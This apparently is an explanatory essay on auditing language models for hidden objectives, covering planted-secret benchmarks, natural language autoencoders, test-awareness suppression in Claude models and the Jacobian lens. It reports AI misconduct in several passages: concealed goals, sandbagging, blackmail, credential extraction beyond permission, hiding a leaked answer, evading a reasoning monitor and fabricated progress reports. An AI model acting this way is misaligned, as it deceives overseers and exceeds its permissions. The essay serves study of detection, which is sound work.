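Each person can play a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. People also vary in skill, and *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (July 2025) describes recruiting enough experts for meaningful statistics as nearly impossible. The project replaced the human players with language models that can talk to the target model and use other tools. Its investigator agent solved the hidden-objective game 13% of the time under standard settings.

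Sheshadri and colleagues then built a much larger test. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a secret loyalty to Russia's interests, and a habit of giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. They planted each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess, which produced 56 models in all. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per run, and a run succeeded if another language model judged any of them correct.

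The best tools used the model's inputs and outputs rather than its internals. With prefilling, the investigator writes the beginning of the target's answer and lets the target continue. With user sampling, the target writes the user's next message, which may reveal something it would not say in its own replies. With text completion, the target continues a passage outside the chat format. None of the three helped overall when the investigator had to write its own prompts, but all of them helped a great deal when another model generated many varied prompts for it.

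| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| User sampling with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Transcripts of automated safety tests | 30.9% |
| Steering toward honesty (uses internals) | 22.3% |

Steering toward honesty hindered the investigator because the steered models often reported faults they did not have, and the investigator wasted time pursuing these false reports. The other tools that used internals were SAEs, a second kind of steering, activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about activations), and the logit lens. The logit lens scores possible next words by applying the model's final scoring step to activations from a middle layer.

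How much these tools helped depended on how the researchers trained the target. When they planted the behaviour with documents and used the weaker training against confession, the five tools raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. When they used example conversations instead of documents, the tools changed the rate by less than one percentage point. With the stronger training against confession, the tools lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 points.

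One group of models was sceptical of AI regulation. Using conversation alone, the investigator discovered this in only 1 of 16 runs on one of these models. It succeeded in 8 runs with an SAE, whose features about regulation and criticism of government led it to ask the right questions, in 14 with activation oracles, and in 15 with generated prompts for prefilling. Another model cheated on programming problems by writing code designed only to pass the tests. The SAE had a relevant feature, for the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A tool with a low success rate may therefore have found useful evidence that the investigator could not interpret.

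Sheshadri and colleagues also mention a game in which investigators without access to the models' internals could not identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. Questioning a model is therefore not always enough, although it worked better than the tools for reading internals in Sheshadri and colleagues' own benchmark.

### Secret words

Other studies hide a single fact, which makes it easier to see whether a method has found it. To make the Taboo models, researchers fine-tune a model to give hints about a word but never say it. The first study of these models, *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), used the logit lens on a model whose word was "smile". While the model was giving hints, the probability of "smile" rose sharply around layers 30 to 37, although the model never wrote the word.

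*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) added two harder kinds of secret. One model followed an instruction that appeared in its prompt in coded form, and another tailored its advice to the user's gender while denying that it knew it. For each method, a smaller language model received the evidence and guessed the secret.

One of the methods used SAEs. Features that are active on almost everything say little about a secret, so the researchers scored each feature $f$ by

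$$\mathrm{score}(f) = \bar a_f \cdot \log\frac{1}{d_f},$$

where $\bar a_f$ is its average activity at the chosen positions in the prompt and $d_f$ is how often it is active in general. If two features are equally strong in the prompt, one that is normally active on 1 token in 1,000 scores ten times as high as one active on half of all tokens. Both SAEs and the logit lens consistently helped the guesser, but prefilling helped more in every setting. An opening as simple as "My secret is:" was often a better tool than access to the activations.

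### Natural language autoencoders

Activation verbalizers are supposed to make internals easier to use by describing them in ordinary language. Researchers can train one on activations paired with questions they already know the answers to, but this limits the training to things they can check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic removed this limit with the natural language autoencoder, or NLA, which learns without known answers. It works as follows:

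1. Researchers record an activation vector $h$ from one layer of the target model, at one token.
2. They insert $h$ into the prompt of a copy of the target, in the place where the vector for a word would normally go. This copy, the verbalizer, writes a short description $z$.
3. A second copy, the reconstructor, has only the target's layers up to the one that produced $h$. It reads the description and computes a vector $\hat h$.
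4. Training adjusts the reconstructor to bring $\hat h$ closer to $h$, and rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that make this possible.

The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained,

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

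This measure does not require the description to make sense to a person. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries in which Claude imagined what a language model would be thinking about at the end of a text. They also penalised the verbalizer for drifting far from that style. The FVE was about 0.3 to 0.4 after training on the summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end of all training. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, so the two copies probably weren't communicating in a hidden code.

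### How NLAs do on planted secrets

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the hidden-objective model with an automated investigator. They trained the NLA and an SAE on general data without the documents about reward models. With the NLA, the investigator could identify the hidden objective without access to the target's training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. The NLA's output sometimes mentioned the invented Oxford study by name. The SAE did not reliably help in any version of the test. It had features for particular habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

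However, the NLA added nothing when investigators could search only the data from the first stage of training, because they often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately. It also did not significantly increase the number of odd habits they found. The output of an NLA trained on a later layer did not mention reward models, so an auditor who picked that layer would have missed the connection.

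The NLA also started as a copy of the model with the secret, so its weights already contained some knowledge of the invented study. It might have used that knowledge instead of reading the activations. Tests on Taboo models avoid this problem by using a verbalizer made for the original model, before anyone planted the secret. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied such verbalizers unchanged to models with different secret words. At positions where the text was identical, the verbalizers gave different answers for three models built from the same original, so they could not have been guessing from the text alone.

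An auditor who has the original model can also subtract its activations from those of the fine-tuned one and use the NLA to describe the difference. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, recovered the secret word from most of their Taboo models this way. Training the NLA further on such differences improved its results on models it had not been trained on.

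Verbalizers can also help with information nobody deliberately hid. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on facts such as the native language of someone who wrote an essay in English. The researchers asked the model for these facts with 32 different wordings, giving it either the text or an NLA's descriptions of four to eight activations. For almost every wording, the model was more accurate with the descriptions. This suggests that the activations held information the model did not use when asked directly, though the verbalizer may have inferred some of it itself.

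### Invented details

NLA descriptions are often wrong about things that anyone can check. For example, an NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly described a text about Korean historical records as mentioning a source called the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions were more reliable about the general theme than about specific details, and that true claims were more likely than false ones to recur at neighbouring tokens. False claims remained about as common throughout training, even as reconstruction improved.

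Deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones. This is expected, because a detail that isn't in the activation shouldn't help to reconstruct it. But the difference was too noisy to use the reconstructor to tell whether a particular claim was true. These checks also cover only claims about the input text. Auditors most want statements such as "the model suspects a trick", which can't be checked by rereading the text.

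Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the problem is the training goal. A description can identify an activation and still be false about what the activation does, just as a library's shelf number identifies one book without describing its plot. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites evidence from Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method. His descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

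Interventions provide stronger evidence. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 had to finish a rhyme, and the NLA's description suggested that the model was planning to end on "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the description to refer to a mouse, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, and steered the model with the difference between them. The model then switched to the new rhyme about half the time. In another test, they changed a description so that even numbers were penalised instead of rewarded, and the model gave more odd answers.

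Šekrst and Geld accept that the altered information affected the model's choice, but not that the experiment revealed a belief. The model could have responded the same way to a representation of its instructions. This is a fair objection to the word "belief", and to the title of Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which refers to turning "Claude's thoughts into text". It matters less to an auditor who only wants to know whether information about rewards influences the answer.

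### When a model explains itself

A verbalizer is usually a copy of the model it describes, so using one is like asking the model to explain itself. Astral Codex Ten points out the risk of asking a copy whether the original is plotting against its developers, since the copy may be deceptive too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reply that training rewards the verbalizer for describing activations fully, so it may be honest even if the original model is not. This is plausible, but the training rewards only how well the activations can be reconstructed.

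There is clear evidence that models' ordinary self-explanations leave out important causes. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, gave models multiple-choice questions with a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong answer. Three models then chose that answer 64 to 68 percentage points more often. When asked why they had chosen it, three of the four models tested mentioned the expert in at most 1.8% of cases, and the fourth in 6.4%.

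These omissions don't show whether the expert's opinion affected how the models produced their explanations, because an explanation can depend on something it never mentions. To find out, researchers have to intervene inside the model. Eftekharizadeh requires them to compare the effect with that of a control made in the same way but without the relevant information:

$$\text{specificity} = \Delta(I_C) - \Delta(I_0).$$

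Here $\Delta(I_C)$ is the effect of intervening on the supposed cause and $\Delta(I_0)$ is the effect of the control. In one model, a direction in the activations predicted very accurately which answer the expert had named. Changing the activations along it had a large effect, larger than changing them along a random direction with similar geometry. But when Eftekharizadeh shuffled the labels and fitted a new direction by the same procedure, the new direction still produced 61–76% of the original effect, so most of the apparent evidence had little to do with which answer the expert had named.

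In the three main models, none of the methods established that the explanations depended on the expert's opinion. A fourth model passed one test, but the changes were unequal in size, which weakens the result. Eftekharizadeh concludes only that the link is "not established", because the methods could have missed it.

The Taboo comparison comes close to meeting this standard for verbalizers because it changes the secret while keeping the text the same. It supports the claim that the descriptions depend on the activations. It does not show how the target model uses its secret word, which would require further interventions.

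### Whether a reliable reader provides understanding

The verbalizer is itself a black box, so nobody can trace its statements to particular parts of an activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that it also cannot reveal the algorithms a model uses or how different layers work together. Some information may be impossible to put into words. For example, a model might be unable to describe the trigger for a hidden behaviour even if a mechanistic method could detect it.

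Still, a verbalizer can be useful before anyone understands how it works. Police trainers can test a sniffer dog with hidden packages and learn how often it finds them, even if they don't know exactly what it smells. If a verbalizer passed many blind tests, people could trust it as a detector in a similar way. By the standards discussed earlier, it would help them predict what they will find, but it would not show that its account matched the steps of the model's computation. That may be enough to decide where an auditor should look next, but not to rule out a hidden aim, partly because the trust would extend only to secrets like those in the tests.

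### How planted secrets differ from real ones

Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted behaviours may be unusually easy to find. Fine-tuning on a narrow subject changes a small, readable part of a model's activations, while an aim that developed during ordinary training might be spread more widely. They cite work in which an automated investigator compared a model's activations before and after fine-tuning, and identified the subject of the training much more accurately than investigators limited to prompting the model. Cywiński and colleagues tried to reduce this problem for two of their secrets by adding ten times as much unrelated chat data to the small training sets.

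How researchers plant a behaviour also matters more than many differences between tools. Across all the tools in *AuditBench*, the average success rate was 51.3% for the easiest type of model and 22.2% for the hardest. Nobody knows which type is most like a future model with an aim of its own. Some tests use realistic misconduct but don't try to make its concealment realistic. In one blind game, Anthropic trained three models to sabotage its work, for example by deleting data, but did not train them to make the sabotage hard to detect.

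Investigators in these games are also told that there is something to find. Every model in *AuditBench* has a planted behaviour, and the investigator gets ten guesses, so its success rate does not show how often it would flag a harmless model. In a real audit, the developers do not know whether there is a secret, and each false alarm could lead to a long investigation.

Accidental faults can provide a different kind of test if researchers later find the cause. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and NLA descriptions of the model suggested why. The team then found training examples that fitted the explanation, in which the prompts had been translated into English but the responses were still in the original language. The team could confirm the cause only because the training data contained evidence of it.

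## Use on frontier models before release

Before releasing a model, a developer has to judge whether it is safe without knowing what problems it might have. Most of the evidence comes from behavioural tests, which put the model in tempting situations and record what it does. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes the tests the company ran before releasing that model in 2025, including an audit of the model's internals. As far as Anthropic knows, this was the first such audit of a frontier model.

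### A model that recognised its tests

In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 faced 100 invented scenarios in which it could do something wrong for its own benefit, such as deleting evidence against itself. It never did, whereas its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, did so about 11% of the time. But in more than 80% of the scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 wrote that it seemed to be facing a test. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside organisation that also tested the model, couldn't rule out that such awareness partly explained its low rate of deception.

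Ignoring the runs in which the model mentions a test doesn't help if the model sometimes recognises a test, and behaves better because of it, without saying so. To look for such cases, Anthropic trained an SAE on a snapshot from post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The researchers then compared each feature's activity in an early snapshot with its activity in the finished model. On the 100 scenarios, the feature whose activity increased most was one they labelled "fake or suspicious content". They measured it only on the prompts, so Claude's own remarks about tests could not have caused the increase. On ordinary documents, the features' activity changed very little.

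The ten features that increased most also included some for word fragments and for the colons in a data format. The researchers followed up the features that fitted the idea of test awareness.

A second method, which needed only the models' scores for the next token, pointed the same way. It exaggerates the difference between a new model and an old one:

$$\text{amplified} = \text{new} + \alpha\,(\text{new} - \text{old}).$$

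If Sonnet 4.5 gives a word a score of 3 and Sonnet 4 gives it 1, the amplified score at $\alpha = 1$ is 5. Text generated from these scores mentioned tests more frequently, and often earlier. The researchers could therefore have noticed the growing awareness without an SAE, but they needed the activations to find out how the model would behave without that awareness.

### Subtracting test awareness

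The researchers built one direction for test awareness from two sentences, "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". They subtracted the activations at the last token of the second sentence from those at the last token of the first to get the direction $v$, then steered the model away from it at every token.

Suppose the activations are (3, 1, 2) for the first sentence and (1, 1, 3) for the second. Then $v$ is (2, 0, −1), and subtracting it pushes the model toward treating its situation as real. But $v$ contains every difference in how the model processes the two sentences, whether or not it has to do with tests.

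The researchers made four directions from pairs like this and took ten more from SAE features with labels such as "living in a simulation or dream". In the 100 scenarios, suppressing any of the 14 directions made Claude mention tests less often. Suppressing some of them also led to misconduct, mostly in 1–5% of the scenarios and at most in 8–9%. The effects were smaller in two other tests.

| Test | Mentioned a test | Misconduct | Highest misconduct after suppression | Misconduct by Claude Sonnet 4 |
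|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 invented scenarios | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | about 11% |
| Sabotaging research | 100% | 0% | a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | not given |

As a control, the researchers pushed the model along ten randomly chosen SAE features. This reduced mentions of tests by less and led to no misconduct, so the misconduct was not just an effect of pushing hard on the activations. The control is imperfect because the random features matched the strength of the other SAE features but not that of the four directions made from sentences. The team also tuned the strengths by trial and error to get large effects without garbled text, and 8–9% is the highest result from 14 directions.

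An explanation that is harder to exclude is that a direction combines test awareness with something else that affects the model's behaviour. Anthropic accepts that it can't definitively rule this out, but considers it less likely because the paired sentences do not mention good or bad behaviour. However, the feature for fake or suspicious content also raises the scores of words such as "fraud". Suppressing this feature could make the model worse at detecting wrongdoing, regardless of its test awareness.

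In one scenario, Claude had been sharing a company's confidential techniques with students, and a maintenance window gave it a chance to delete the files that proved it. Claude normally refused to delete them, without mentioning a test. When researchers suppressed an internal direction associated with being tested, it deleted them. This suggests that unspoken awareness of being tested had contributed to the refusal. But the steered model also, unusually, didn't discuss whether it should delete the files, and Anthropic notes that the steering may simply have impaired its reasoning.

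To see whether the features mattered without steering, the researchers took 1,000 samples from the earlier snapshot, which misbehaved slightly more often. Among runs that didn't mention a test, the features predicted misconduct better than chance, but only weakly, so they explain a small part of the model's natural behaviour.

So we can't treat 8–9% as the rate at which Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave in real use, because the suppression may have left some awareness in place or caused other damage. The evidence better supports the conclusion that awareness of tests accounts for some of the model's good results. Anthropic thinks the rest reflects real improvement, since even the most effective suppression left the finished model's misbehavior rate below Sonnet 4's. It recommends more realistic tests, which would reduce the need for this kind of correction.

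### Reading Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which the company withheld from public release, describes examining the model's internals on a larger scale. During post-training, the team regularly sampled transcripts and measured features for concepts such as deception, distress and reward hacking (gaming a task's scoring). An automated system flagged transcripts in which a feature was unusually active compared with a reference set. Claude sorted these and removed harmless ones, such as those where the model was only reading about deception. People then reviewed the most worrying transcripts. In one, a feature for "strategic manipulation" was active while the model searched for files that might show how its task would be scored.

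The search commands were visible in the transcript, so the feature mainly helped the team decide which transcript to open. The published examples don't show how much misconduct the system missed, or whether a language model reading the same text would have found as much.

Features were a less reliable guide to preventing misconduct. In another episode, a user asked the model to submit a signed change to some code. The model lacked the credentials to sign it, and the user objected that it had managed before. The model then searched for credentials and finally tried to extract them from the memory of the program supervising it. Features for security risks and unsafe code were active during this.

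When the researchers strengthened the feature for unsafe and risky code, Mythos Preview searched for credentials less, often because it stopped, called the task unsafe and refused to continue. When they suppressed the feature, the model also searched less, but because it kept to ordinary ways of doing the task. The claim that suppressing such features made the model more aggressive therefore does not match this experiment. The refusals also appeared well before the steering was strong enough to make the output incoherent, which rules out the explanation that steering had broken the model.

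In some other settings, moderately strengthening the feature increased misconduct, and only stronger steering produced refusals. Anthropic thinks the feature represents both the risky action and a negative judgement of it. If so, a monitor can use the feature as a warning, but no one can predict from its label whether strengthening it will encourage or prevent the action.

More surprisingly, steering toward calm emotions, such as "peaceful" and "relaxed", made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. Steering toward frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect. The researchers also found that, in sessions without steering, positive emotion directions were more active before destructive actions than before harmless ones. This makes it less likely that steering created the connection.

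The researchers were less successful at explaining where the misconduct came from. The effects of individual features often changed during post-training, so the team couldn't attribute a change in behaviour to a feature becoming more or less active. They could sometimes trace the misconduct by searching the training data for key phrases or commands.

### The leaked answer

The internal readings seem most revealing in an episode where Mythos Preview came across the answer to its task. The researchers had told it not to read certain database records. While fixing an unrelated problem, it wrote a search that was too broad, and the results included the answer, 0.917. It submitted that number without disclosing the leak and widened the margin of error to avoid suspicion.

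No worrying features were active during the original search, which Anthropic takes as a sign that the leak was accidental. Once the answer appeared, features for cheating and privileged information became strongly active. The activation verbalizer produced statements such as "I need to avoid looking like I knew the ground truth". But the model had also written in its reasoning that its margin of error should look "tight but not implausibly tight", so anyone reading that reasoning could have discovered the concealment.

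The internals therefore mainly support an interpretation of behaviour that was already visible. The absence of a warning from the SAE is some evidence that the model had not planned the leak, but it is weak evidence because an SAE can miss features. The episode also does not show whether the intention the verbalizer described was present in the activations or was inferred from information about the text in them. Anthropic treats the recurrence of a concept across tokens as solid evidence that the model represents it. That would support the claim that the model represented concealment, but not every sentence in the verbalizer's output.

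### Test awareness in later models

Anthropic also looked for test awareness in Mythos Preview, but published accounts give different rates. One account gives 8–17% of runs, while Failure-First, an outside research project, gives 7.6% of turns in audits. *Claude Mythos Preview*, a page on a third-party wiki, quotes the card as giving about 29% of transcripts. Failure-First also reports the 29% figure, but as the rate of awareness of safety violations. Some of the differences may come from what each figure counts. If the model shows awareness in one turn of a 20-turn conversation, that is 5% of the turns, but the whole transcript is counted as showing awareness.

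Suppressing the model's awareness of being tested modestly increased its cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from whoever had set it up. The suppression had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation, which could mean that the model behaves similarly whether or not it recognises a test, or that some of the awareness remained.

Anthropic relied partly on behavioural tests of whether Mythos Preview could keep a secret for reassurance that it had no hidden aims. In one test, researchers told the model to complete a harmful side task during a long job without alerting a monitor that could read its reasoning. It succeeded about 4–5% of the time, compared with 0–3% for Claude Opus 4.6. In another, it had to keep a password from a persistent questioner, and no model tested was particularly good at this over long conversations. Anthropic was moderately confident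 that Mythos Preview, if consistently misaligned, could not have avoided detection throughout the assessment.

That argument will weaken as models get better at concealing what they are doing. When models had a lot of room to reason, Mythos Preview did better than earlier ones at the side tasks because its written reasoning mentioned only the main task. If this continues, evaluators will learn less from written reasoning and have more need for methods that read models' internals.

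Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless actions in pursuit of a user's goals. The recklessness was visible in the model's behaviour, and its internals indicated that it represented these actions as transgressive while taking them. Anthropic also found internal representations in Claude Sonnet 5 that could largely distinguish tests from real use, though these had so far affected its behaviour only modestly.

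### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, an Anthropic method that estimates which words an activation tends to make the model produce, now or later in the text. Unlike SAE features, the method's directions are already associated with words.

A Jacobian is a table of slopes. Here it records how much each number in the final layer would change if each number in an earlier layer changed slightly. In a text about Wimbledon, a representation of grass might push the model toward "tennis", but in most texts it would not. The researchers therefore average the slopes over positions in the text and 1,000 prompts, which leaves mostly the connections that hold across contexts:

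$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{lens}(h_\ell)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

Here $t$ is the position of the activation and $t'$ is the same position or a later one. Multiplying by $J_\ell$ estimates what the activation will contribute to the final layer, and $W_U$ turns this into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens is the same calculation without $J_\ell$, and it works less well in early layers.

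The main experiment used questions with an unspoken intermediate step. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude has to identify a spider. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then exchanged the strengths of the spider and ant directions. With the two directions in a table $V$, the swap is

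$$c = V^{+}h, \qquad h' = h + V(\sigma(c)-c),$$

where $V^{+}$ finds the two strengths $c$ and $\sigma$ exchanges them. If the strengths are 5 for spider and 1 for ant, the swap subtracts 4 times the spider direction and adds 4 times the ant direction. Everything at right angles to both directions stays the same. Claude's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 such questions, swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

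Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers themselves, to check whether the spider direction already contained some of the answer "8". If it did, swapping that direction would not be evidence of an intermediate step. The intermediate swap took effect about 17% earlier in the network than the answer swap, as one would expect if the model identifies the animal first and then works out the number.

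They also found the intermediate concept with a probe that didn't use the lens, and split the probe's direction into two parts. The part made up of a few J-lens directions accounted for only about 10–15% of the probe direction's variance, but swapping that part alone changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials. Swapping the rest worked in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when they held the relevant J-lens strengths fixed. The rest represented the same concept but had much less effect, which is strong evidence that the lens picks out something the model uses for these questions.

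### Using the lens in audits

Gurnee and colleagues also used the lens to look for test awareness in Sonnet 4.5. In their scenario, Claude learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair, which gave it material for blackmail. They removed the directions for 28 words such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation". The rate at which Claude mentioned a test fell from 71% to 3%, and attempts at blackmail rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. These results agree with those in the model's system card, but they come from the same company and only six prompts. Like the earlier directions, those for words such as "fake" may also help a model recognise deceit outside tests.

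In another case, an auditor gave Claude Opus 4.5 invented search results claiming that Anthropic had closed its interpretability team and released unsafe models. Claude ignored the results and reported research progress that it had made up. While Claude read the results, the lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which suggests that Claude took the results for an attempt to manipulate it. This is a plausible reason for ignoring them, whereas the answer alone might suggest that Claude was protecting Anthropic. The lens output doesn't explain why Claude made up the progress.

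Researchers also used the lens to find signs of planted secrets, though not in blind tests. In a model trained to please reward models, "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top words even on unrelated prompts. The logit lens showed neither. But the researchers knew the secret and counted words related to it. An auditor who didn't know it would have to pick those words out from ordinary ones such as "chat" and "assistant". In a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning, words such as "trick" and "secretly" appeared before that stage, after training on documents about cheating. These words could reflect what the model had read rather than what it intended to do.

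### The global workspace claim

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, begins with the observation that people can describe an image that comes to mind, but not the processes that adjust their posture. According to global workspace theory, many specialised processes in the brain work separately, and information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace that makes it available to the other processes.

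Gurnee and colleagues argue that the activations contain something similar, which they call the J-space. It consists of combinations of a few J-lens directions, typically no more than 25 at a time, and accounts for at most a tenth of the variance in the activations. In one experiment with a Spanish passage, replacing "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space made Claude say that the passage was in French and name a French author when asked for an author who wrote in the same language. But when asked to continue the passage, Claude wrote fluent Spanish. The information in the J-space therefore affected some tasks but not others, as the theory predicts.

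A workspace should also make the same information available to many processes. The researchers tested this by swapping one country, month, animal or number for another in 16 kinds of question. The model ranked the intended answer first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the swap's strength. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for numbers. This supports the idea that many processes share some concepts, but either the model uses other concepts differently or the lens represents them poorly.

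Some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. The lens selects directions by their effect on the words a model produces, so, as the researchers acknowledge, one would expect those directions to affect what the model reports. The researchers also suggest that one could define a task as automatic if it doesn't need the J-space. Under that definition, the claim that automatic tasks don't need the J-space would be true whatever the experiments found.

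In another experiment, the researchers fed the model a blend of the vectors for two countries. Early layers reflected the proportions of the blend, while later ones mostly settled on one country. The shift happened at about the depth where the J-space starts to carry useful content, and it resembles the sudden entry of information into the brain's workspace. But a network could settle an ambiguous input this way without having a workspace. Gurnee and colleagues say it is unclear whether the two processes match, and they found no clearly separate processors like those in the theory. Information also moves forward through the layers in a single pass, without the feedback loops that the theory describes in the brain.

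The title's claim that these representations "form a global workspace" therefore goes further than the data. The experiments support the narrower but still important claim that a small set of word-linked directions has an unusually large effect on what Claude reports and on some of its multi-step reasoning. The paper takes no position on whether Claude has experiences, and it does not claim that all misaligned reasoning passes through the J-space. Well-practised misconduct might not need the J-space, so finding nothing suspicious with the lens would not rule out misalignment.

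Anthropic invited outside specialists, including two neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, to comment before publication (*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, describe several rounds of discussion with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, during which the paper changed partly in response to their questions. This scrutiny is useful, but it is not an independent replication of the experiments. *J-Space*, an outside write-up, reproduces a small example of the lens on an open model and concludes that the work does not show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

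### Evidence that developers report about themselves

Outsiders can repeat the method on open models, but they can't repeat the experiments on Claude without access to its weights. They also can't check the training snapshots or internal transcripts that Anthropic used for Mythos Preview. The company chooses which models to study, which episodes to describe and how much detail to give, and it benefits if readers trust its safety checks.

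Anthropic has also published results that don't flatter it. The audit of Sonnet 4.5 made the model's perfect score on the 100 scenarios look less impressive. In a risk update for Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It didn't consider them a significant safety risk for that model, but said the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable ones. In the later card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it reported greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. Publishing such results makes the reports more believable, but it doesn't enable anyone else to find errors that the company missed.

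Outside researchers can use models they train themselves to test the reasoning behind the experiments. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes a project in which Hua and his colleagues trained models to act differently during evaluations. Researchers can know how such a model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, which nobody knows for Sonnet 4.5. They can then check whether suppressing the model's test awareness brings out the same behaviour.

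## The field's track record and pace

Researchers have been trying to explain how neural networks work internally for more than ten years. That is long enough to assess how well their exciting results have held up, and whether their understanding is catching up with the models or falling behind.

### Five methods that raised hopes

In May 2025 Hendrycks and Hiscott listed five lines of work that had caused excitement but, in their view, had not held up. The oldest is feature visualization, introduced in 2015, which produces images that strongly activate a chosen neuron in an image classifier. Some neurons seemed to detect recognisable things such as whiskers, but many responded to several unrelated things, and images that had not been hand-picked were often too strange to match with any concept. The list also includes saliency maps, the BERT neurons whose apparent meaning changed with the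 dataset, and SAEs, all of which did badly in tests described earlier. The remaining entry is a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a large language model from Google DeepMind.

Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that mechanistic interpretability has had "roughly nonexistent" returns despite millions of dollars of investment, and that planners should assume it won't work out. The Chinchilla study is a good check on this conclusion because it applied circuit analysis to a model about 600 times the size of GPT-2 small.

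### What the Chinchilla study found

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, studied how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions with options labelled A to D. The model has to work out which answer is right and then produce its letter. The second step can be difficult for language models. A version of Chinchilla with 7 billion parameters scored 26% when it had to give the letter, about the same as guessing, but 32% when the researchers scored it on the text of the answers. The full model, with 70 billion parameters, scored 68% on letters and 65% on text. The researchers studied only how the full model finds the letter, not how it works out the answer.

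The researchers calculated how much each attention head and MLP directly raised the correct letter's score relative to the average of all four letters. Out of about 5,200 heads and MLPs, 45 accounted for 80% of the total positive effect. When they copied the activations of these 45 from one question's run into another's, the model mostly gave the first question's letter. So the standard methods for locating a circuit worked on a large model.

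Explaining what the parts compute was harder. The researchers concentrated on a group of heads that attend from the end of the prompt to the correct label and copy its letter. They split each query $q$ and key $k$ into its average over many questions and a deviation $\delta$ from that average, which gives their product four terms:

$$q\cdot k=\bar q\cdot\bar k+\delta_q\cdot\bar k+\bar q\cdot\delta_k+\delta_q\cdot\delta_k.$$

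Only the last term carried much information about which letter was right. Compressing the deviations to three dimensions did not worsen the heads' performance. In the most influential head, the keys for A, B, C and D formed the corners of a tetrahedron, a shape that needs exactly three dimensions. This suggested that the heads use a general representation of "the Nth item in a list".

To test this idea, the researchers changed the prompts. Replacing line breaks with semicolons or dropping the introductory sentence made no significant difference. But when they relabelled the options with random capital letters (e.g. O, E, B and P), the compressed version recovered only a third to a half of the loss. The heads therefore seem to use both general information about position and something specific to the letters A, B, C and D.

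Hendrycks and Hiscott say that the study took months and that the circuit did worse when the format changed "just slightly". The second claim holds for the random letters but not for the other changes in format. Chinchilla did the task badly with the labels 1 to 4, so that result is little evidence for or against the explanation. The study found a real but partial mechanism for one step of one task, a modest result for months of work.

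### Criticisms from 2023

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie had made similar complaints in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023). He argued that researchers usually use interpretability to explain what they have already discovered in other ways. For instance, they noticed grokking by watching a network's accuracy, and only then examined its internals. Projects to label every neuron in vision models had not changed how engineers make such models safer. He also doubted that anyone could judge whether a system is dangerous from a list of its features, because a feature that responds to guns could belong to a dangerous system or to one that recognises dangerous objects.

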